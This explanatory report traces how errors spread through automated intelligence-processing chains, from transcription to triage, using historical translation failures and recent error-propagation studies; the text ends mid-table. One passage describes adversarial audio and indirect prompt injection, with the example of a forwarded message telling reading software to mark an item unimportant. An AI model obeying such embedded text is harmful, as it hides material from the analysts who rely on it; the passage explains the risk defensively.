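# How errors and deception spread through automated speech, translation, extraction and summarization in intelligence work

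## What happens to a recording between interception and finished report?

Signals intelligence agencies collect other people's communications, such as phone calls, radio traffic and text messages. Much of this material is in languages that few people at the agency understand, and there is far more of it than linguists could listen to. People write and speak quadrillions of words a day, according to IARPA (2021), the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, and having humans translate them would be enormously slow and expensive. Agencies don't need everything they collect translated, but they do need to know roughly what a recording contains before deciding whether a linguist should spend an hour on it, and they increasingly use software for that first check.

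The software is often a *cascade*, a chain of separate models in which each one's output is the next one's input. Speech recognition transcribes the recording in its original language, and machine translation puts the transcript into the analyst's language. Further models pick out names and dates, match them to database records, write a summary and decide whether to raise an alert. The process ends with the *finished report*, the analytic product that reaches a commander or policymaker.

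### One call, without errors

Suppose an agency intercepts a phone call in Arabic on Monday, 4 May 2026. After some small talk, the caller says, "Karim Nasser will deliver the pipes to the clinic on Thursday." This example is invented, and every stage of processing in it works perfectly.

The recording arrives as a sound file with a little data about the call, such as the two phone numbers and the time. The speech recognition model cuts the sound into very short slices and estimates which words could have produced them. It produces many candidate sentences, each with a probability. Engineers can keep the best few as an *n-best list* or store many more in a *lattice*, a compact graph of alternative transcripts and their probabilities. In a plain cascade, the model passes on only the top candidate, as a line of Arabic text. This discards the other candidates, along with any evidence that the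 second-best sentence was almost as likely as the best. The text also leaves out everything in the voice that is not a word, such as a laugh, a sarcastic tone, or a long pause before "pipes".

The machine translation model receives that line of text without the audio and produces the English sentence quoted above. In doing so, it scores other renderings, such as "tubes", or "bring" for "deliver", and discards them. A human translator who was unsure of a word could add a note, but the model's sentence doesn't show whether another rendering scored almost as high.

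Next comes *entity extraction*, which finds the people, places, organizations, dates and events mentioned in a text. From the English sentence it fills in a small form:

- person: Karim Nasser
- place: the clinic
- event: delivery of pipes
- date: Thursday, which the software converts to 7 May from the date of the call

Later stages may work from this form instead of the sentence, and the form holds less detail. "Will deliver", "might deliver" and "was supposed to deliver" can all become the same entry.

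*Entity linking* then decides which existing database record an extracted name refers to. Arabic names can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet, so the database may hold a Karim Nasser, a Kareem Nasir and a Karim Naser, who could be three men or one. The software scores each record on the name and any other clues it has, such as a phone number or a town, and passes on only the record with the highest score. Here it correctly picks the record of a dealer in plumbing supplies, and it matches "the clinic" to the right building in the right town. Unlike the earlier stages, entity linking also adds information, because it connects a sentence that contained only a name to a particular man's address, his relatives and anything else that anyone has filed about him.

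The summarizer writes an *abstractive summary*, which uses new wording instead of sentences copied from the source: "Plumbing dealer Karim Nasser to deliver pipes to clinic, 7 May." The summary leaves out the small talk and the fact that someone else said this about Nasser, who was not on the line. It also includes "plumbing dealer", which came from the database and was never said in the call. An analyst can tell which details came from the call and which from the database only if the system has kept the *provenance* of each one, the record of its source and what happened to it on the way.

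The last stage is *triage*, the automatic sorting that decides which items a person will see. This agency is following the repair of the town's health service and has a standing rule about deliveries to the clinic, so the line appears on an analyst's screen as an alert. The analyst writes in a finished report that repairs at the clinic can probably begin after 7 May, which is true but only mildly useful. Triage discards more than any other stage because it discards whole calls. If the score had fallen below the threshold, the recording might have stayed in storage without anyone reading any of it.

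### Scoring a transcript and a translation

Engineers have a standard score for each of the first two stages, and both compare the software's output with a human's version. The score for speech recognition is the *word error rate*, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. The sentence about Nasser has eleven words in English, though in practice engineers would count the Arabic words. If the software writes "Karim Nasser will deliver pipes to the new clinic on Tuesday", it has deleted one "the", inserted "new" and substituted "Tuesday" for "Thursday". Those three errors give a word error rate of about 27%, and the missing "the" counts as much as the wrong day.

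*BLEU*, the best-known score for machine translation, measures how many of the word sequences in the output, usually one to four words long, also occur in a human reference translation. It runs from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more overlap, and includes a penalty for output that is too short.

### A mistaken stage and a deceived one

A processing stage is mistaken when it gets wrong an input that nobody has manipulated, for example when the line crackles and the software wrongly writes "Tuesday". It is deceived when somebody has shaped the input to cause the error. The input can be *adversarial audio*, which is sound that an attacker has altered or generated so that a model writes words a human listener would not hear. It can also be text containing an *indirect prompt injection*, which is a passage that a language model follows as an instruction when it should only process it. An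 example is a line in a forwarded message that tells any software reading it to mark the item as unimportant.

Static and a deliberate attack may produce the same wrong sentence, but an attacker chooses the error. Static can fall on any word, including many that do not matter. An attacker will target the name or the date, and can do the same to the next call, so that a second recording seems to confirm the first. A word error rate measured on ordinary phone calls reflects errors from static but not from attacks.

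If the caller suspects a wiretap and makes up the delivery, the finished report will be wrong even if every model in the chain works perfectly. Spies have faced that problem for as long as they have listened to telephones, but the chain adds places where a falsehood can enter after the call ends.

### Two research programs: GALE and MATERIAL

Chains of this kind are at least twenty years old. In 2005 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was starting a program called Global Autonomous Language Exploitation (GALE). *Integrated Linguistic Resources for Language Exploitation Technologies* (Strassel, Cieri and colleagues, 2006) describes a design with three components. Transcription converts speech in any language to text, translation converts foreign text to English, and "distillation" then automatically answers an analyst's request for information. Distillation covered roughly what extraction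 and summarization do in the Nasser example.

Even then the people building GALE were uneasy about the joints. One contractor, BBN Technologies, planned to integrate the components into a single process, as Butterfield (2005), in *DARPA taps BBN Technologies for language translation work*, reported, instead of using the "traditional linked approach" of one stage after another. So the cascade was already the old-fashioned option in 2005. (Engineers now speak of a *direct model* when one model goes from audio to the final output without handing text from one separate system to another. BBN's plan, which still had components, did not necessarily go that far.)

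In slides from a 2006 machine translation conference, Olive (2006) put the accuracy of existing Arabic and Chinese translation technology at 55% for text and 35% for speech. GALE's targets were 75% for text and 65% for speech a year later, and 95% within five years. These figures are no guide to current models. The same slides presented the 2006 technology as good enough for triage, with a 95% cut in workload. An analyst can still learn from a mostly wrong translation that a broadcast concerns a bombing and not football. Such a translation is a much weaker basis for saying who did what on which day, and nothing in the English text shows when a reader has moved from triage to relying on those details.

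*Machine Translation Evaluation for GALE*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes scoring the translation itself by edit distance, which counts the changes that separate one text from another. The military communications association AFCEA described a BBN version of the system that transcribed, translated and distilled Arabic news in near real time, with installations as far away as Baghdad. But this version handled news and blogs, and a newsreader in a studio is much easier to transcribe than two people on a bad phone line.

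IARPA's later program, MATERIAL, began in October 2017 and was to run for 47 months. It reversed the order of the process by starting with the analyst's question. An analyst types a query in English, such as "air attack", and the system searches speech and text in, say, Pashto and returns short English summaries of whatever seems relevant. IARPA's *MATERIAL* (2022) lists speech recognition and translation systems for nine languages: Tagalog, Swahili, Somali, Lithuanian, Bulgarian, Pashto, Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian. Most of these are "low-resource" languages, which have little training data. Users could replace one component model, such as the translator, with a better one without rebuilding the rest.

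IARPA's *Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language (MATERIAL)* gives the aim as "monolingual triage of multilingual datasets", which means that someone who knows only English decides which Pashto recordings deserve attention. That person cannot check a summary against the original. The summaries were also "query-biased", meaning that the software wrote them to show how a recording was relevant to the question. MATERIAL measured success by whether the whole system found the relevant documents with few false alarms. This is a sensible test of a search engine, and a better one than scoring each stage alone, but a recording about an air attack counts as a success even if its summary gives the wrong village.

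### Chains in use

The fullest public description of a processing chain running on real military intercepts is *A New Era of Warfare* (2022), published by Primer, an American company that sells software to defense and intelligence agencies. In early 2022, Russian commanders in Ukraine were talking on unencrypted radio, and internet-connected receivers carried some of the traffic. Primer recorded it and ran it through its own models. Software first removed static and discarded every segment that contained music or speakers of other languages, then transcribed the speech and translated it into English. Human experts checked the output for trouble spots. Separate models then identified topics, summarized the dialogue, time-stamped orders, and picked out weapons, names and places. Primer says one afternoon's work revealed that Russian troops were under heavy fire, were losing tanks and had orders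 to retreat.

The Nasser example has no counterpart to the filter at the start, which discards recordings before any model produces text. The filter could discard a recording of a soldier talking over music.

Primer was fairly candid about errors in the later stages. Its weapons model, trained the year before on the crisis in the Donbas, did not recognize "helis" as helicopters. The location model had not learned to detect map coordinates, which artillery units use all the time. The summarizer performed poorly when speakers kept repeating their own names, as people do on the radio. Current models would probably recognize "helis". But the company gave no error rates for any stage, and it advertised that analysts no longer needed to know Russian, even though a Russian speaker is the person most likely to notice that the system has missed a helicopter.

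Ukraine has its own tool, Griselda, which extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian communications and feeds it into the forces' shared battlefield picture, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. The study, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, says AI replaces 99 percent of the human labor in sound and text analysis, but that figure doesn't measure how often the output is right.

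The evidence on Israel comes from investigative journalism. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) and +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* described a large language model built on intercepted Palestinian conversations, about 100 billion words of Arabic according to one source. The officer who led the project said in a public lecture that existing models could handle only standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents, not spoken dialects. The system was meant to answer questions about particular individuals. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed,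 but it was unclear at the time whether the army had begun using it.

The same investigation describes smaller models that are closer to the chain described here and that Unit 8200 was already using. They transcribed spoken Arabic, translated it into Hebrew, classified the results and made them searchable by keyword. Commanders in the West Bank could read intercepts in Hebrew without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centers, and could pick people for arrest based on what they read. If that is accurate, machine translations were reaching people who could act on them, with no linguist and possibly no finished report in between. The army did not answer specific questions but said that professionals lead a rigorous process to ensure that the intelligence is as accurate as possible.

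The US National Security Agency (NSA) has said the least for its size. In 2023 its director at the time, Paul Nakasone, said it used AI "primarily within our signals intelligence mission" (Defense One, *NSA ‘recently completed’ AI strategic study, director says*, 2023). In September 2026 its cybersecurity chief spoke of using AI to help analysts sift very large stores of data, which would make tasks that take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). Another NSA official, Kosiba, has said that the agency has used AI for decades and that its people give the final approval. As GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* reports it, however, that approval concerns whether AI systems comply with laws and regulations, which is different from checking a transcript against its recording.

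The NSA has not made public which models it runs on intercepted calls, in what order, or with what error rates. When the American Civil Liberties Union requested records in 2024, it could say only that the agency "may" apply language processing to intercepted calls and texts (ACLU, 2024). ACLU of Florida listed the few known uses, including support for human language processing, and added, "that's about all we know." Britain is no more open, and researchers there had to piece the picture together from leaked documents, cryptic procurement notices and policy statements, according to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026). None of these accounts includes a word error rate, a translation score or a count of wrong names for a language chain that an agency runs. Almost all the available measurements come from laboratory tests on recordings that researchers were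 free to share.

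## How did translation fail intelligence agencies before automation?

The public record is much better for human translation than for automated translation, because historians, auditors and commissions examined the files after several disasters. They found three kinds of failure: sometimes nobody translated a message in time, sometimes linguists or editors mistranslated it, and sometimes a sound translation reached a president or minister without the doubts that had been attached to it. Automation reduces the delays but leaves most of the other two problems.

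### Recordings that waited too long

On 10 September 2001 the NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic. Its linguists translated them on 12 September, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington. The English wording that became public depended on who leaked it. CBS News reported "tomorrow is zero hour" and "the match begins tomorrow". CNN (2002) had "zero day", and Buncombe (2002), in *US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September*, had "the match is about to begin". Of the two versions of the "match" message, only "begins tomorrow" gives a date. An outsider can't tell which is closer to the original without the Arabic.

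Official accounts are less specific about what the intercepts said but more definite about the delay in translating them. The Senate and House intelligence committees' *Joint Inquiry into Intelligence Community Activities Before and After the Terrorist Attacks* (2002) found that the NSA intercepted communications between 8 and 10 September 2001 that pointed to possible terrorist activity, but did not translate or distribute them until after the attacks. It also found translation backlogs across the agencies and a readiness level of only 30% in the most important terrorism-related languages.

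The NSA's director at the time, Michael Hayden (2002), argued in *Statement for the Record* that translating the two items on 10 September would not have told anyone very much. They gave no place, no method and no hint of aircraft, and the agency had already reported more than 30 warnings that summer that something was imminent, none of which had matched an attack. The speakers might even have had other news in mind, since assassins had just killed Ahmad Shah Massoud, the leader of the Northern Alliance in Afghanistan. Hayden was defending his agency, but his argument is a good one, because a translation would have been one more message among many similar ones.

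He also asked whether the NSA changed the order in which it worked through its recordings when the first plane hit at 8:46 a.m. on 11 September, but he did not answer in public. If it did, the attacks may be the only reason linguists reached these two messages as early as the 12th.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General measured the FBI's translation backlog by comparing the hours of audio collected for counterterrorism and counterintelligence with the hours the bureau's linguists had reviewed. It did this in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004) and again in *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005). For the office's third audit, in October 2009, this report takes its figures from summaries by Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, and its dates from Transpanish's *FBI's lack of translators*.

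| Audit | Period | Audio collected (hours) | Not reviewed (hours) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | October 2001 to December 2003 | 1,675,268 | 499,611 | 30% |
| 2005 | October 2001 to March 2005 | 2,589,918 | 707,742 | 27% |
| 2009 | Fiscal years 2003 to 2008 | about 4.8 million | about 1.2 million | 25% |

Most of the unheard audio in these totals came from counterintelligence, which includes a lot of routine monitoring, and the FBI told the auditors that it never intended to translate all of it. Some of the audio was static, but the bureau could not say how much.

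For counterterrorism alone, the size of the backlog at the start of 2004 depended on the counting method. The 2004 audit added up the hours in languages such as Arabic and Pashto and found 123,638 unreviewed, or 20%. The FBI objected that this total included cases unrelated to terrorism, and put its own backlog at 2,800 hours, less than 1%. A year later the auditors counted by case and got 7%. Even by the FBI's narrower method, which removed duplicates and closed cases, the backlog doubled from 4,086 hours in April 2004 to 8,354 in March 2005. None of that was in the highest-priority cases, but 72% was in cases of the second-highest priority.

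The FBI was short of linguists. It assumed that one full-time linguist could review 1,000 hours of audio a year, so the backlog in the 2004 audit would have taken about 500 full-time linguists a year to clear, and the FBI had about 1,200 linguists in all, many of them part-time. But the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General also found problems that hiring more linguists would not have fixed. When storage filled up, the recording systems automatically deleted old sessions, and in three of the eight offices tested these may have included al-Qaeda sessions that nobody had heard. Copies survived in an archive, but the archive did not record which sessions a linguist had reviewed. The network that sent audio between offices was also unreliable. Of 1,382 al-Qaeda sessions that reached the headquarters translation center in April 2004, 36% missed the FBI's 12-hour limit and 149 took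 more than fifteen days.

Software helps with the linguist shortage. Speech recognition and machine translation can produce a rough English version of a call soon after it ends, so a thousand hours of calls no longer takes one person a year to work through. This is the strongest argument for automating the work, and it is a very strong one because agencies are still short of linguists.

With automation, agencies still have to choose which calls a person reviews. A call that triage ranks too low goes unread, just like an untranslated one. In 2004 the FBI's statistics at least listed unheard recordings as unheard, whereas a call that software has transcribed, translated and ranked low can count as processed even though no one has read it.

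### "Two comrades" and "two ships"

In 1941 American codebreakers were reading the cables that Tokyo sent to its ambassador in Washington, Kichisaburo Nomura. On 4 November the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, cabled Nomura new terms for a settlement. In the American translation, Togo called them a "revised ultimatum". Defense lawyers at the Tokyo war crimes trial later argued from the Japanese text that he had written something closer to a final set of concessions. They found a similar slant in an instruction about how long Japanese troops would stay in parts of China. In the American version, Togo told Nomura to answer "vaguely" that it would be 25 years, but the Japanese apparently gave 25 years as a rough goal.

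Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, read these translations while he was negotiating with Nomura, and both word choices made the Japanese look less sincere. How much harm they did is still disputed. The translators rendered other messages correctly, including one of 22 November that set a deadline of the 29th, after which events would follow automatically. Hull also objected to the Japanese army's presence in China, and a better translation would not have resolved that objection.

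The damage is easier to trace in the Gulf of Tonkin, where three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, on 2 August 1964. Two nights later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another attack and fired at radar contacts, but no North Vietnamese boats were there. Robert Hanyok reviewed 122 intercept reports for *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, an internal NSA history from 2001, and found that North Vietnam's navy had spent that night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August.

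The trouble began with an ambiguous phrase in the first part of a message about three boats, intercepted by Marines at a listening post in Phu Bai, South Vietnam. The phrase, *hanh quan*, can mean a military operation but also a long march or movement, so for a boat it might mean just a voyage. The message named no target, but the Marines sent out a warning, at the highest priority, of an operation against the American patrol. Navy linguists at San Miguel in the Philippines thought the same intercept was about refueling a boat. They gave their report a lower priority, and it went out about two hours after the patrol's destroyers had stopped shooting. John Herrick, the captain in command at sea, had only the Marines' version and did not know that the attack in it was their interpretation.

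Another mistake followed that night. San Miguel intercepted two more short messages, a few minutes apart. In the first, according to the Navy's linguists, the North Vietnamese reported that they had shot at two planes, damaged at least one, and "sacrificed two comrades". In the second, they reported seeing enemy aircraft fall into the sea and thought an enemy vessel might be damaged. NSA headquarters combined the two messages into one translation, in which the North Vietnamese had shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships".

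Hanyok shows from the timing that the translated text could hardly have been a report on a battle that had just ended, though it looked like one. The North Vietnamese had the first message ready to send barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Somebody had already had to write it, encipher it by hand and probably relay it through another station, so it must have originated at about the moment the shooting began. He thinks that the two comrades were casualties of the real fight on 2 August, and that the second message described American flares and gunfire seen from a distance. The NSA's translation left out the times that would have alerted a reader to the problem.

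The agency sent out the translation at 2:33 p.m. Washington time, while Herrick's doubts about the attack were arriving from the Pacific. Shortly before 5 p.m., Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, met the military chiefs to decide whether the attack had happened. They relied on five pieces of evidence, and two of them, the sunken boats and the planes, came from the same faulty translation.

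Hanyok finds it hard to imagine the American air strikes of 5 August without the intercepts. But by his own chronology, President Johnson had approved the strikes by two o'clock, half an hour before the NSA issued this translation, so it can't have prompted the order, though it may well have kept doubts from reversing it. In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's policy director, accepted that there had been no attack and that the agency had probably merged two reports, but held that the strikes rested mainly on eyewitness accounts from the destroyers. McNamara had told the Senate in 1968 that he would have gone ahead without the intercepts.

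Nobody has explained how "comrades" became "ships" in the NSA's translation of the Vietnamese message. The agency's crisis team probably had fewer than ten people, who worked shifts of twelve to sixteen hours, and some of its linguists were only a year or two out of language school. One of them remembered arguments about how to put the Vietnamese into suitable English, but no orders to change words. The team was also unsure whether the message was about that night, and decided by what Hanyok calls a mental coin toss.

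The Vietnamese text would probably settle the matter, but it is missing. Giles thought the NSA might have destroyed it under its normal rules for raw intercepts. In *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006), Hanyok answered that the missing papers were numbered reports and their attachments, records of a kind the NSA had kept for other messages from the same days. He also quoted a December 1967 memorandum in which the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said the original intercepts were in an NSA store in Baltimore.

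The 2004 FBI audit is a rough guide to how often linguists make mistakes in routine work, but a better one than crises are. At four offices, supervisors had reviewed the work of 151 experienced linguists and found 17 of them, about 11%, unsatisfactory. Another 107 had not been reviewed because the only people who could check translations were busy translating. The 11% shows that human translation was imperfect, but it can't be compared with a machine's score because the audit did not count wrong words.

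A current translation model would be unlikely to turn comrades into ships, but *hanh quan* is harder, because software given an ambiguous phrase without context has to choose one reading and pass it on, as the Marines did. In 1964 two teams read the same intercept independently, so anyone who compared their reports would have seen the disagreement. If every listening post uses the same model, their translations will tend to agree even when they are wrong. An agency could restore the second opinion by running a different model over the same message, which takes little compute, but somebody would still need to look when the two differ.

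### Doubts that dropped away

The summaries the NSA wrote after the night of 4 August were more confident than the translations they were based on. In the third, on 6 August, the agency claimed to demonstrate "irrefutably" that the North Vietnamese boats had fought a planned action. One item in it read "Khoai had met the enemy"; Khoai was probably the commander of the torpedo boat squadron. Hanyok traced this item to an order that San Miguel had translated as an instruction for what a boat must do when it meets the enemy. The summary therefore reported an instruction as something that had already happened, an error that entity extraction can also cause. Another summary described two single-propeller aircraft seen from a merchant ship as two bombers.

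The summaries did not cite their source reports, although agency practice required it, so readers could not check them against those reports. Hanyok counted 59 intercept reports related to the supposed attack. The chronology that the NSA compiled in October used six of them, all of which could suggest North Vietnamese aggression. When Senate committees investigated in 1968 and 1975, the agency drew on the chronology for its answers.

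Hanyok concluded that officials had presented the intercepts so as to keep the full story from decision-makers. Giles disagreed, writing that the chronology was an internal history with very few readers and that the agency had sent its reports to a wide range of officials as they came in. He had strong evidence in Johnson's memoirs, where the president recalled the phrase "two comrades" and experts telling him that it could mean two boats or two men. The doubt had therefore reached Johnson by word of mouth, but later readers had only the written record, in which the summaries gave the two ships as fact.

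"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who flew to Munich in November 1999. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* reports that he applied for asylum in Arabic and halting English. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The BND passed his claims to the Americans but did not let them question him about the plants until March 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq. His story therefore reached Washington as an English account of what a German agency had reported, though no mistranslation is known to have been central to the case.

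The Americans could not be sure what languages Curveball spoke. In May 2000 a Defense Department official assigned to the CIA was allowed to meet him, apparently to look for physical signs that he had survived an accident with biological agents. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that the official was surprised to hear him speak excellent English, because the Germans had said he spoke none. The official also noticed that Curveball was hungover and worried that he might be an alcoholic. Some CIA officers saw that his memory improved while he was pursuing an immigration deal and got worse once he had it.

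Few of these doubts reached senior officials. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had the mobile plants. His claim relied mainly on information that the CIA had obtained indirectly from Curveball, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. When CIA officers finally confronted Curveball with findings from Iraq, he could clarify little, and the agency concluded that he had invented his access to the project. The WMD Commission, which President Bush had appointed to examine the prewar intelligence, reported in 2005 that the Pentagon's human intelligence service had not tried to validate him. It also faulted analysts for discounting the early warnings, although these had suggested that he was unstable more than that he was lying.

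The allies still disagree about who dropped the doubts. Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister at the time, insisted that Berlin had passed them on. Kundnani (2011) quotes him on the German position: "He could be a liar but he could be telling the truth." Either the Americans used the claim despite this warning, as Fischer's account implies, or the warning never left Germany.

Same-day machine translation of every interview would have brought Curveball's fabrications to Washington sooner. It could have helped by giving American analysts his full answers instead of another agency's account of them, if the BND had shared the recordings. But translating what he said about the weapons plants would not have revealed his drinking or his convenient memory. American sourcing rules now require analysts to describe how reliable a source is. A chain of automated language tools can pass on that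 judgment only if someone has recorded it and every later stage keeps it attached to the claim.

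## Do errors multiply, cancel or grow along the chain?

If an agency has tested each of its models separately, the simplest way to estimate how often the whole chain gets a call right is to multiply the stages' accuracies. In an invented example, given correct input, speech recognition handles 90% of calls correctly, machine translation 92%, entity extraction 90% and summarization 95%.

0.90 × 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.708

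Under this *product rule*, about 71% of calls are processed correctly, even though each stage is at least 90% accurate. With ten stages at 95% accuracy each, only about 60% of calls would be correct.

The rule assumes that any mistake at any stage ruins the result, and that the stages are independent, so a call the first model got wrong is no harder than average for the next one. Real chains violate both assumptions, usually in ways that make the rule too pessimistic.

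### Hard calls are hard for every stage

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the calls are clear and 20% are noisy. The noisy calls are harder to translate and summarize even from a perfect transcript, because people on a bad line shout, repeat themselves and leave sentences unfinished.

| Stage | Clear calls | Noisy calls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
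| Machine translation | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Entity extraction | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Summarization | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Whole chain | 0.867 | 0.274 | 0.748 |

Each stage has the same average accuracy as before, but the chain now gets 74.8% of calls right instead of 70.8%, because the errors fall on the same calls and a call with several errors counts as wrong only once. For any two stages, the gain over the product rule is the covariance of their accuracies, which measures how far they rise and fall together from one call to another. For recognition and translation, the gain is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.97 − 0.62) × (0.96 − 0.76), or about 1.1 percentage points.

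Given only the four stages' average accuracies, the chain could get anywhere from 67% of calls right, if no two stages failed on the same call, to 90%, if their failures overlapped as much as possible. The product rule's 70.8% is near the bottom of that range. A chain can do worse than the rule when calls that are easy for one stage are hard for another, as when two people speak in allusions over a very clear line.

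The chain gets a clear call right 87% of the time and a noisy one 27% of the time, so neither 70.8% nor 74.8% helps an analyst much in judging a single call. An analyst who follows a commander with a bad radio will get mostly wrong results about him, even though the agency can truthfully say that the chain is right three times out of four.

Rayner, Carter and colleagues (1994), in *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems*, measured the effect in a real chain. Their system translated spoken English into spoken Swedish for people planning air travel, with a vocabulary of about 1,500 words. They ran 1,001 new utterances through it, and skilled judges checked the output after each of four phases. Where a phase had failed and a correct output was available, the researchers put that in and let the next phase continue from there. The four phases had success rates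 of 78.8%, 84.1%, 89.7% and 78.2%. Multiplied together, these predict that 53.5% of utterances would fail. In fact 46.2% did, so the rule overstated the error rate by 16%. (The invented calls above happen to give the same 16%.)

The recognizer got 212 utterances wrong. Even with perfect transcripts of these, the next phase, which works out the meaning of a sentence, failed on 36%, compared with 10.5% of the utterances that the recognizer had got right. Sentence length does not seem to explain the difference. Long sentences are hard for every stage, but the overstatement was slightly larger, at 19%, among utterances of ten words or fewer. Rayner and colleagues thought it more plausible that developers had built all the components around similar data, so every component handled typical sentences better than unusual ones.

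That software is more than thirty years old, and its components have little in common with current models, but the mechanism probably still applies. *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025) put sentences through repeated rounds of translation and found that some degraded quickly whichever system translated them. Current models also learn from overlapping collections of text, so a dialect that is rare in one model's training data is likely to be rare in the next model's.

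The 1994 count kept the product rule's other assumption, that every stage must succeed. An utterance was normally counted as a failure if the recognizer wrote "a" for "the", even if the Swedish translation was perfect.

### Absorbed, passed on or amplified

A later stage can do three things with a mistake in its input. It *absorbs* the mistake if its output is as good as it would have been without the mistake. It *passes on* the mistake if the same wrong detail appears in its output and causes no other errors there. It *amplifies* the mistake if its output is wrong about more than the input was.

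Bagpiper, an audio model from a team led by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, makes transcription mistakes, but most seem not to affect its answers. It first writes a long description of a recording, including the words spoken, and then answers questions from that description. In *Bagpiper*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 333 questions about speech. They then used another language model to correct the transcripts, based on the output of a separate speech recognizer, and asked Bagpiper the questions again. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 73.0%, a net gain of two questions.

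However, there may have been few mistakes to absorb. Bagpiper's word error rate on a standard set of audiobook readings is 2.5%, and the software that supplied the corrections also makes mistakes. Bagpiper still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and most of those failures must have had causes other than the transcript.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested whether a planted error persists through repeated rewriting. A small language model rewrote a brief containing twelve made-up facts six times, each time from the previous version. After the third version, a program replaced one person's name with another plausible name. The wrong name was still there at the end in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the message format. Zeng detected no damage to the other eleven facts.

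Zeng points out that no later stage could have corrected the name, because nothing else in the brief implied the right one. Whether the surrounding text implies the right word largely explains which errors a chain absorbs. If the software drops a "the" or misspells "deliver", the rest of the sentence still makes the meaning clear. But in the invented call about Karim Nasser's pipes, nothing else in the sentence would show that the day was Thursday and not Tuesday. Most names, dates, numbers and places are just as hard to infer from context, and an intelligence report consists largely of them.

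An example of amplification comes from *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, September 2026), a test that uses quiz questions in spoken Telugu, a language of southern India. One question was about the cause of ringworm. The speech recognition software got a few letters wrong in the first two words, which turned the question into roughly whether "Samar" comes from hunting. The language model that received this transcript answered "heat" instead of "fungus". A reader who saw only the answer could not have known that the transcription had changed the question.

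### How much damage do bad transcripts do?

For the full VākQA test, Akkiraju and colleagues took 2,001 questions from quiz videos on YouTube, and five people checked the transcripts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each question twice, once from the correct transcript and once from a transcript made by speech-recognition software. Gemini also graded the answers from 1 to 5. The software's transcripts were poor, with a word error rate of 30%. Using them made the grade worse for 11.9% of questions, better for 4.8% and no different for 83.3%.

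Although almost a third of the words in the transcripts were wrong, five answers in six got the same grade as with the correct text. Some of those grades stayed the same only because Gemini couldn't answer the question from the correct text either. Some of the improvements are probably luck. But the transcripts changed one grade in six, so the net loss of about 7 points understates how much they mattered.

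In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) had a computer voice read 1,500 Korean questions, mixed in background noise at seven levels, and gave the resulting transcripts to four language models. Each model also received a correct written passage that contained the answer. In the lightest noise, the models kept about 99% of their score with correct questions. In moderate noise, with about 7% of the characters wrong, they kept 96%. In the heaviest noise, which made half the characters wrong, they kept 67%.

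The scores held up well at first and then fell steeply. Stronger models started with higher scores, but all four models lost about the same fraction, because the missing information was no longer in the text. Jung and Choi also added a sentence warning the models that the question came from speech recognition and might contain errors. This changed the two largest models' scores by less than one point in a hundred and made one of the smaller models clearly worse.

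In Korean, a single wrong character can change the question. One transcript turned a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar into one about the "first dynasty" (in translation). The same amount of noise would probably do more damage to an intercepted call, because the models in this test had a correct passage to work from and an intercepted call comes without one.

Speech recognition software often leaves out punctuation, and even this small omission can make a translation worse. Chongbang, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed the punctuation from correct Nepali text without changing any words, and the BLEU score of the English translation fell from 29.0 to 23.1. They then built a full chain from Nepali speech to English text. Adding a model that restored punctuation before translation raised its BLEU score from 31.5 to 36.4.

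A more ambitious version of that repair reached only 32.8. It first deleted the spaces between words, because the recognizer sometimes ran words together, and then had the model put them back, which apparently introduced new mistakes. The differences were smaller in human ratings than in BLEU. On a five-point scale for how much of the meaning survived, the better repair raised the average only from 3.58 to 3.67. But on 30 sentences chosen for their names, the raters strongly preferred the ambitious version, at 3.89 against 3.27. That is a small sample, but an agency that picked its repair by the average score would have picked the one that did worse on names.

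### Which stage is to blame?

A wrong summary rarely shows where the error entered the chain. To find out, engineers can replace one stage's output with a correct version, usually made by people, then rerun the later stages and see how much the result improves. The 1994 researchers did this by hand for each phase of their system. The VākQA grades make the same test possible for a chain of speech recognition and machine translation that ends with Gemini answering the question.

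| Text that Gemini received | Average grade (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
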